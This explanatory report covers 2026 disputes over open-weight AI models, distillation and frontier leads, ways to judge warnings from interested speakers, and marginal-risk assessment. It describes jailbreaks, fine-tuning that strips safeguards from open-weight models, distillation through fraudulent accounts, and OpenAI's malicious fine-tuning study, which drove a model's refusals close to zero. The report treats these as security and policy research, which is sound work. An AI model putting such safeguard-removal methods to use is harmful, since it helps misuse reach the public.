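# Open-weight AI models and model distillation: the risks, and how to judge claims about them

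## What are open weights, distillation and a frontier lead, and what is said to be dangerous about them?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) release leading models this way, and Meta has done the same with its Llama models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, which means they sell access over the internet without releasing the weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of training their models on answers from closed American ones. The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time. Closed models are at that level now, and open-weight models follow some months later.

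During 2026, company researchers, officials and legislators described publishing model weights, distilling models and holding a frontier lead as dangerous. Others saw the danger in closed weights or in attempts to stop distillation. Much of the argument depends on what is in the weights file that a developer publishes or keeps private.

### Weights, and what a person can do with them

A language model's weights determine what output it produces from an input, such as a question. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department that studied open weights under a presidential order, describes them as numerical values that a model learns in training from many examples. "Parameters" means nearly the same thing. When Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fortune (2026) gave its size as 2.7 trillion parameters. The company published the weights on 27 July and by then put the figure at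 2.8 trillion, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which is under five bits per parameter and fits on an ordinary external hard disk.

A closed company's model weights are the file it has most reason to guard. A thief who got them would have the model's abilities without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, as Helen Toner explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security and once sat on OpenAI's board.

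Customers of a closed service never receive the model's weights. They type into a web page, or their software sends requests through an API (the channel by which one program calls another), and the developer's computers run the model and return an answer. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that this lets the developer check who its users are, limit how much they send, monitor them and block them at any time. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it further at a small fraction of the original cost, but the developer keeps the weights. The model may also change without notice or become unavailable, and foreign customers' access can depend on a government decision in which they have no part. Invezz (2026) reported that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. *AI Export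 Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (Tech Times, 2026) reports a broader effect, saying the order cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it privately, on their own or rented machines, without sending anything back to the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. They can fine-tune it on whatever they like, merge it with other models, or shrink it by storing the weights less precisely. The developer can't cut off their access, and they can pass copies on. Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point where anyone could stop the distribution. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, lists most of these as benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, along with some kinds of safety research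 that require the weights.

The dangers come from the same abilities. A developer cannot monitor a model on someone else's machine, and cannot stop someone who already has the file by banning their account. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new language, but with different examples it can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. UK AISI's testers say developers lose these controls permanently. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found that it may be harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST (2026) added that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards however well it resists prompts. Safeguards on closed models can fail too. NTIA mentions "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse, and harmful fine-tuning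 through an API. However, the developer of a closed model can still respond after finding such a problem.

Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even in compressed form, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Their figure for DeepSeek v3 was $256,000. At their prices and memory sizes, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill twelve of the larger H200 chips, which would cost roughly $380,000. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but only people who can buy or rent a data-centre machine can run it. Some small models, by contrast, run on a personal computer. According to NTIA, large models tend to sit in commercial data centres, so legal measures such as takedown requests have some effect on them that they lack on small ones.

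### Open-weight does not mean open-source

Companies and newspapers often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably. Moonshot AI, for example, calls Kimi K3 "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than open weights in its definition of open-source AI. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama does not meet this definition, as The Decoder reported, and neither do many other models.

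GLM-5.2 is an example of this gap. According to NVIDIA (2026), its weights have been on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, since 16 June under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences. But NVIDIA's information card for the model lists the size of its training data, and how Z.ai collected and labelled it, as "Undisclosed". A person who downloads GLM-5.2 can alter it freely but cannot rebuild it or look up what it was trained on. This matters for the accusations of copying because any outputs taken from a rival's model would be in the training data.

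Closed models also vary in how open they are. A developer can share the weights only with vetted researchers, or release a model in stages, leaving time between stages for problems to appear.

### Distillation, export controls and the lead

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Today, Toner explained, this mostly means prompting one model for text and training another on it, which is how Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. Unauthorised distillation uses a rival's model as the teacher, against its terms of use. Anthropic calls this a "distillation attack".

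It differs from stealing weights. The student's developer gets answers, which can shorten or replace some stages of training, and never the teacher's file.

Export controls are government limits on supplying certain goods, software or services to foreign buyers. In AI, they have mostly covered the advanced chips that companies need to train and run large models. The June order against Anthropic applied the same idea to the use of a finished model.

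A frontier lead is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. This lag can differ from one ability to another, so the lag in hacking may not be the same as the lag in biology.

### Three claims and their opposites

Most of the warnings come down to three claims, each with a rival:

1. Publishing the weights of a capable model is dangerous. *The opposite:* keeping them closed is dangerous.
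2. Copying a rival's model by distillation is a danger to security. *The opposite:* distillation is an ordinary technique.
3. A lead in the hands of closed companies protects the public. *The opposite:* such a lead endangers the public.

On publication, UK AISI's testers write that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Researchers at Anthropic made the charge against a particular product after Z.ai brought out GLM-5.3: Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that it came "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had a different harm in mind. If open-weight models came out on top everywhere, he warned, the result could be "full AI communism", a phrase quoted in Scientific American's *China’s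 open AI strategy is changing the race*. Z.ai's founder Jie Tang took the other side when he launched GLM-5.2, in the week of the order against Anthropic: "The path to AGI must never be enclosed by high walls." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields.)

In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of unauthorised distillation. Lichtenberg (2026) described a years-old debate behind the accusation about where fraud ends and standard practice begins. In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusation and extended it to six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The next day a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is "essentially a neutral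 technical means" that American firms also use, some of them on Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

Fasano and colleagues say a frontier lead gives defenders a head start. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complete cyberattack tools on its own, only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. UK AISI similarly refers to "preparation time". Toner worries that the private companies in the lead are building systems that could upset the international order, while Congress and the executive branch can see little of that work. The Chinese ministry accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly in computing power.

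Nearly all of these speakers benefit if people believe them, which is a reason to check their claims but not to assume they are false.

The "opposites" are argued against each other, but they can often both be true. It may be dangerous to publish a given model and also dangerous for a handful of companies to control all the good ones. In the dispute over copying, even the accusers accept the opposing claim. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the US agencies call it legitimate and useful. They object to the fraudulent accounts, the scale and the purpose.

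### Fact, cause and policy

Each claim also combines a factual part (what happened), a causal part (what it leads to) and a policy part (what to do about it). The parts need different evidence, and one may be true while another is false.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) makes a factual claim, a causal claim and a policy claim. The factual claim is that three companies held over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Server logs and payment records can confirm or refute this. The causal claim is that models built through distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities reach foreign armies and surveillance agencies, and everyone else too if the developer publishes the weights. Checking this requires tests of the finished models and an estimate of how good they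 would have been without Claude, which server logs can't provide. The policy claim is that industry and government should act together, and that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips.

Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thinks it unlikely that distillation is the sole or even the primary reason they keep up. She also warns that some countermeasures would block legitimate customers. The three agencies agree with her that the distillation is happening but, unlike her, hold that it forms the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

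One can accept that safeguards on published weights are easy to remove without concluding that publication should end. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, stated that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model. The report's first group of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", calls for a competitive open-weight model from the United States. According to their press release, House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees had examined whether American companies must choose between expensive or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Much of their concern is about whose open weights businesses run. Moving from the fact to a policy on release also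 requires a comparison with what people could already do, because the decision depends on the marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds.

In the debate over the frontier lead, the facts are the least disputed part. Defenders had Mythos Preview first, and five months later Fasano and colleagues found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Whether those five months made the public safer depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws were repaired in that time and how many defenders had access to Mythos Preview. The proposed policies are also compatible with one another. Toner, for example, wants companies to guard their weights more closely and to disclose more about what their models can do.

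### The events of 2026

Seven events come up often in these disputes. The date given for GLM-5.3 is that of an early report, SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

- **23 February:** Anthropic's distillation accusations
- **April:** Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic)
- **13 June:** GLM-5.2 (Z.ai); weights on Hugging Face, 16 June
- **16 July:** Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI); weights, 27 July
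- **By 17 August:** GLM-5.3 (Z.ai)
- **8 September:** NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation
- **20 November:** House report on Chinese open-weight models

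## How should a warning be judged when the speaker profits from it?

Anthropic and Z.ai each gain if people believe their warnings, but the warnings could still be true. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. For example, a locksmith who tells a customer that her lock is easy to open hopes to sell her a new one, but her lock may still be bad.

A locksmith who profits from selling new locks might tell a customer that her lock is weak even if it were good, so his interest affects how far she should trust his word. But if he then opens her door in ten seconds with a hairpin, his motive hardly matters, because she has seen for herself that the lock is weak.

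### How much an interested warning proves

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much such a warning should change a listener's estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and a company that would gain from the alarm then warns her. Such a company gives a warning in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 60% of cases where it is not. In 1,000 cases like this, the danger is real in 300, and the company warns in 270 of them. It also warns in 420 of the 700 cases without danger. Since 270 of its 690 warnings are true, the listener should raise her estimate from 30% to about 39%.

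A speaker with nothing to gain might warn about real dangers as often as one who profits from the warning, but seldom about false ones. The strongest warning comes from someone who loses by giving it, such as a developer who admits that its own product is dangerous. Developers rarely admit this even when it is true, but they almost never do so when it is false.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if there is none | Listener's estimate afterwards |
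|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 39% |
| Has no stake | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 79% |
| Loses from alarm | 0.3 | 0.02 | about 87% |

The estimate depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the company that gains, 9 for the speaker with no stake and 15 for the one that loses.

Someone who completely distrusts the company might think it would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger is real. Her estimate should then stay at 30% after the warning, not fall. A warning is evidence of safety only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no danger than when there is, and few companies have a reason to do that.

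She would learn more from the company's silence than from its warning. The company stays quiet about 30 of the 300 real dangers and 280 of the 700 false ones, so her estimate should drop to about 10% if it says nothing. If three such companies warn her independently, her estimate should rise to about 59%, but if two of them are only repeating the third, it should stay at 39%.

Good evidence can make a warning credible even when the speaker profits from it. Suppose the company also publishes a test that outsiders can repeat, and the test had an 80% chance of giving the published result if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. The estimated probability that the danger is real then rises from 39% to about 84%.

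### Talk that costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker who is free to exaggerate. The listener must act on the speaker's word without being able to check it, and no message is harder for the speaker to send than another. Economists call this "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the speaker reports only a range in which the truth lies. They also showed that, in a sense, the listener learns more when the two sides want more similar things.

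A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose a danger is rated from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand, and the speaker always wants the listener to believe a figure 10 points too high. Exact figures are useless because the listener would subtract 10 and the speaker would add another 10. But the speaker can credibly say "low" or "high" if the listener takes "low" to mean 0 to 30 and "high" to mean 30 to 100, and acts on the midpoints, 15 and 65. When the true danger is 20, the speaker wants the listener to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the speaker says "low". The speaker can convey up to seven such levels if the bias is only 1 point, but no information at all if it is 25 points or more.

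An interested speaker's rough grading of a danger may therefore deserve some trust when its precise figures do not.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the same idea with a job applicant. Her employer can believe what she says about her ability if she would be miserable in a job beyond it, but learns nothing from her claim if she wants the better-paid job regardless. The paper also describes a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore everything and speakers therefore have no reason to say anything meaningful. This equilibrium is logically consistent, but Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd where people share a language and have no reason to lie. Real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

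### Evidence a speaker can withhold but not fake

The conclusions change when the speaker can stay silent but can't lie, because any statement can be checked. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the box has no label, they should assume it is empty. A seller who expects this reasoning does best to state the true number.

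Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a buyer. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom pointed out that this works only if the buyer can tell that the salesman is holding something back. He then considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. A developer that publishes its model's results on five benchmarks out of twenty is in a similar position to the salesman.

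People are often less suspicious than this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a simple disclosure game. Players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the other players were too trusting when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

Silence is harder to interpret in AI than when a seller leaves the label off a box of apples. Grossman assumed that disclosure costs the seller nothing. Z.ai may be keeping quiet about GLM-5.2's training data to hide outputs copied from a rival, but it may also want to protect a trade secret or avoid a copyright suit. A security team that withholds the details of an attack may be hiding a weak result, or it may not want to help attackers.

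*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty and fully checkable disclosure as opposite ends of a continuum. Warnings about AI often combine claims from near both ends. For example, a company may publish a test score that others can reproduce alongside a forecast of what criminals will do with the model, which nobody can check yet.

### What sponsorship does to research

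Medical researchers have measured how much a financial interest affects findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion in the product's favour (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. Only four papers covered harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

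The sponsored studies looked no worse than the others on the usual checks of method, and they did better on blinding, which means hiding who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than other studies' conclusions did. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways the reviewers thought a sponsor could influence a study, including the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. A reader who checks only whether a company ran its experiment properly would miss most of these.

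Companies have reason to pay for trials of products they expect to work, which may explain part of the difference without any bias. The ratios also come from medicine and may not hold for AI. Still, they suggest that a financial interest can bias research without making it worthless.

### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government, and was surprised that some companies feared he would get rid of costly rules. He explained this in 1983 with a story about laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they sell illegal liquor while the bars are shut (Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*).

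The bootleggers' support is a reason to look closely at the rule, which closes legal bars and leaves the illegal trade alone, but it has no bearing on whether alcohol is harmful. Yandle notes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that others had used his theory to explain things as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. Since almost any rule benefits somebody, finding a bootlegger proves little. One person can also be both bootlegger and Baptist, like an engineer at a closed lab who sincerely fears open weights and owns shares in the lab.

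The main groups in the AI disputes can gain from either kind of message.

| Speaker | What alarm could bring | What reassurance could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | Limits on free or copied rivals | Fewer limits on their own models |
| Open-weight developers | Attention for a powerful model; users who fear dependence on closed labs | More downloads and lighter rules |
| Chip sellers | Orders from governments afraid of falling behind | More buyers at home and abroad |
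| Cloud firms | Customers who prefer a managed service | Fees for hosting open-weight models |
| Security firms | Demand for defensive products | Cheap models to build products on |
| Governments | Support for controls on a rival country | Growth and influence for national companies |
| Researchers | Grants and attention | Continued access to weights |
| Campaign groups | Money from funders worried about AI | Money from funders who favour open technology |

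People often scrutinize reassurance less than alarm because it sounds modest, but the speaker may have just as much at stake. Nvidia sells chips to American and foreign AI developers, so it has an interest in arguing that sales abroad are safe. A closed lab can warn about a competitor's weights while reassuring people about its own product. Government testers have no product to sell, but they work for a country that wants its own companies to win.

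In August 2026, people with opposite interests commented on GLM-5.3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which supports open releases, suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated. It cited government tests in which a different model, Kimi K3, never achieved the most severe kind of attack in 41 tasks. But the article also reports that Kimi K3 was the weaker model on that benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, scoring 32.2% to GLM-5.3's 54.4%.

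Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of safety testing with outside partners. This looks like an admission against interest, because it delayed the release and drew attention to a danger. But Z.ai also published a record score for finding software flaws, and a delay on safety grounds advertises a model's strength. The delay is better evidence than a competitor's press release, but weaker than the 87% case.

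### Seven tests

These questions apply to alarm and reassurance alike:

1. What does the speaker claim, and compared with what? "Dangerous" can mean more dangerous than a search engine, than last year's models or than a closed model with its safeguards on.
2. Does the evidence support that claim or a weaker one? A model that finds flaws in test software may or may not help a criminal break into a bank.
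3. Can outsiders check it? Anyone with the hardware can rerun a test on published weights. Only the company can open its customer records, which matters for Anthropic's accusations of copying.
4. Would the speaker say it if it were false? For the imaginary company that gains from alarm, the probability was 0.6. It should be lower for a speaker who has often said things that cost it money.
5. What does the speaker leave out? It may be a failed test, a cost or an awkward comparison. The speaker may also have a good reason for leaving it out.
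6. Does the remedy fit the danger, and whom does it favour? A real danger can serve as the argument for a rule that mostly hurts the speaker's competitors.
7. Does the speaker act as if it were true? A company that fears a capability should restrict it in its own products too, including when that loses customers.

The speaker's motives and conduct matter most when outsiders cannot check the evidence. A bad answer to the question about remedies counts against the proposed rule, but does not make the factual claim less likely to be true.

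### A past case: GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish its weights, although AI researchers at the time usually shared their trained models. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use such models to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It published a version 8% of the size, as MIT Technology Review reported, then larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

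The claim was cautious. OpenAI listed misuses it could imagine, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam, and called its decision an experiment that might be wrong. But in February it did not compare these misuses with what propagandists could already do without the model. By May it was considering marginal risk. It judged the medium-sized version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full one, and noted that many others could already train something similar.

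OpenAI's first evidence was GPT-2's scores on language tasks and samples of its text that OpenAI admitted choosing by hand. On familiar topics, about half of the model's attempts were reasonable. This showed that GPT-2 could write fluently, but not that people would misuse it on a large scale. Later studies gave stronger evidence of what the model could do. OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell found 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. However, a person had selected the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.

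In February outsiders could not test the full model. OpenAI later gave four research institutions access to it, and in November anyone could download it.

Many academics thought OpenAI would have given its warning about GPT-2 even if it were false. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported their charge that the company wanted media hype for a model that was nothing special. OpenAI did gain attention, and its announcement ended by inviting people to apply for jobs. But it was not yet selling access to its language models, so it had no closed product to protect. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the announcement before they co-founded Anthropic, so their worry about publishing models is older than that company's commercial interest in keeping models closed, though that does not make the worry correct.

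OpenAI had not said how much computing the model took, so Howard estimated the cost himself. The previous GPT model had needed eight graphics chips for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. Renting 80 chips for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. At that price, withholding the weights would keep GPT-2 from small organisations, but not from a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which Howard considered the most likely serious misuse. It would also deny the model to people who might build defences with it.

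Delaying the release addressed a different danger, that a new tool would arrive before anyone had prepared for it. Howard expected the delay to gain at least a couple of months, and compared it to warning software makers about a flaw before publishing the details. But he could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision more firmly, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

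OpenAI's conduct mostly matched its warning. It reported back after six months as promised, studied how to detect text generated by GPT-2, and waited before releasing each larger version. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. In November the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 of the version already public, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release it. By then, other developers had released larger models.

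The company also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. But the full model had not been public during those nine months, so the lack of evidence could mean either that the danger was never large or that the delay worked.

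## How is the added danger of an open-weight release measured?

While OpenAI was holding back GPT-2, it began to ask what the model would add to the tools propagandists already had. This added danger is called the marginal risk of a release. It is the probability of harm if the developer publishes the weights, minus the probability if it doesn't. If criminals have a 10% chance of carrying out some attack this year without the model and a 12% chance with it, the marginal risk is two percentage points and the absolute risk is 12%.

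Marginal risk can be negative if defenders gain more from the weights than attackers do. It leaves out the size of the harm, though a two-percentage-point increase in the probability of a pandemic matters more than the same increase for a wave of spam. At least one of the two probabilities, harm with the release and harm without it, has to be estimated, because the developer either publishes the weights or doesn't.

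### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, based on the way computer security teams model threats:

1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how an attacker would go about it, and who the attacker is. A lone hacker and a government have different resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, without open-weight models.
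3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open-weight models add once steps 2 and 3 are taken into account.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. For the first, finding software flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. Defenders had the same tools, along with layered protections and bounties for people who report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had automated the search with an open-weight model, and they thought defenders would benefit from such models too.

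The other was making sexual images of real people without their consent. People had long been able to do this with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques. But open-weight image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and even non-experts could then use the fine-tuned versions. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk and no good way to stop the models from spreading. They thought it more practical to target the fine-tuned versions and the images themselves.

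A developer can't take back the weights in either case, so irreversibility alone does not show how much a release adds.

The low estimate for software flaws depended on the assumptions in step 6 that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. Those assumptions date from February 2024 and need checking again after Claude Mythos Preview's success at finding flaws, so the estimate for a 2024 model can't be assumed to hold for a 2026 one.

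### What the early studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Six were incomplete, and four of those, on targeted phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence for step 4. The biology study showed that an open-weight model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The same information was on the internet, but the study did not compare the two. Two other studies, both from early 2024, did compare them and found that language models gave no significant advantage over internet access in getting the information needed for a biological attack.

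An incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues stressed, but it cannot show by itself whether open-weight models increase the risk.

People from organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, helped write the framework. Requiring evidence of added danger suits them because it puts the burden of proof on critics. However, they also used the framework to reach an unfavourable conclusion about open-weight image models, which would have been less likely if they had designed it only to defend their employers. They also admitted that it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with unforeseen dangers, and so is not enough to decide whether to release a model.

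### How NTIA used the idea

NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report that the US president had ordered, considered both marginal risks and marginal benefits in public safety, geopolitics, society, and competition and research. NTIA did not quantify either, and wrote that doing so would be "extremely difficult" even for someone who could predict exactly how well future models would perform.

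NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor open-weight models. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the plan, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, officials would collect evidence, evaluate it and then act if necessary, possibly by imposing restrictions. As part of the evaluation, they would track how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. NTIA wanted to use closed models as "leading indicators", since open-weight models would probably have similar abilities within months or years.

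This gives the government some warning, but only if it has decided what to watch for. NTIA left the thresholds for action to be worked out later. Its report also covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, the minimum in the president's order, although NTIA acknowledged that smaller models were catching up with larger ones.

### The answer depends on the baseline

Marginal risk is relative to a baseline, whatever the attacker would otherwise use. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that an earlier brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, suggested two baselines: closed models and older technologies. Existing open-weight models are a third.

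The measured danger can depend heavily on what the new model is compared with. For example, an attacker might have a 4% chance of success with web search alone, 9% with an older open-weight model, and 10% with the newly published one. Suppose a closed model is as capable as the new one but has safeguards that stop four out of five attempts to misuse it. When they stop him, he falls back on web search, so his overall chance with the closed model is 5.2% (a fifth of 10% plus four fifths of 4%).

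| Baseline | Chance of success without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 4% | 6 points |
| Closed model, safeguards stop four attempts in five | 5.2% | 4.8 points |
| Older open-weight model | 9% | 1 point |
| Closed model, safeguards never work | 10% | 0 points |

A critic of the release could say that it more than doubles the danger while the developer says that it adds almost nothing, and both would be using correct figures.

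The right baseline for a release decision is what would happen if the developer kept the weights private. The attacker would then use the best tool still available, the older open-weight model, so the release adds one point. If the closed model's safeguards never worked, he would use that model instead, and the release would add nothing. The comparison with web search measures what AI as a whole has added, which matters for policy but isn't the effect of this release.

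The added danger also depends on who the attacker is. A government with its own models may gain nothing from a release that helps a beginner a great deal. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run any tests, covering at least these attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Similarly, medical researchers publish a trial's plan in advance so that they can't change the question after seeing the results.

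### When the baseline drifts

In the example, the 9% baseline resulted from an earlier release. If every developer compares its model with the latest one available, the danger can grow a lot without any single release looking dangerous.

Suppose the chance of some attack is 5%, and five developers each publish a model that raises it by two percentage points. A rule that let each release add at most three points would permit all five, although together they would triple the chance to 15%.

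Measuring each release against the original 5% doesn't solve the problem. The fifth developer would be held responsible for ten points, but eight of them would remain if it cancelled its release. A 12% ceiling on the absolute risk would instead allow the first three developers to publish but not the fourth. The fourth might object, correctly, that its model was no more harmful than the first, but the earlier releases would have left too little room under the ceiling.

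Imprecise tests make the drift harder to notice. If a test can't detect increases smaller than three points, all five developers can honestly report finding no increase. The baseline can also fall, for example when software companies repair flaws or when firms that sell DNA start screening their orders.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that small increases in danger across successive releases can add up to a large one. Its writers work for Z.ai and for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety. They propose that developers periodically review whether the threshold for release should change. But they would also match precautions to a model's distance from the closed frontier, with lighter measures for models well below it. A model of fixed ability would therefore need fewer precautions each time the closed companies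 move ahead. This would suit Z.ai, whose models trail the closed ones. The framework does include "red lines" at which a developer should suspend a release whatever its competitors have done, and these limit how far precautions can loosen if the developer enforces them.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open-weight models usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. The refusal rate describes the model as released, but attackers can change the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight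 models.

The researchers therefore took the attacker's role, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one like gpt-oss from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which has a model try a task many times and rewards its successes. One round rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

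The comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which are open-weight, and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level in its safety rules at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

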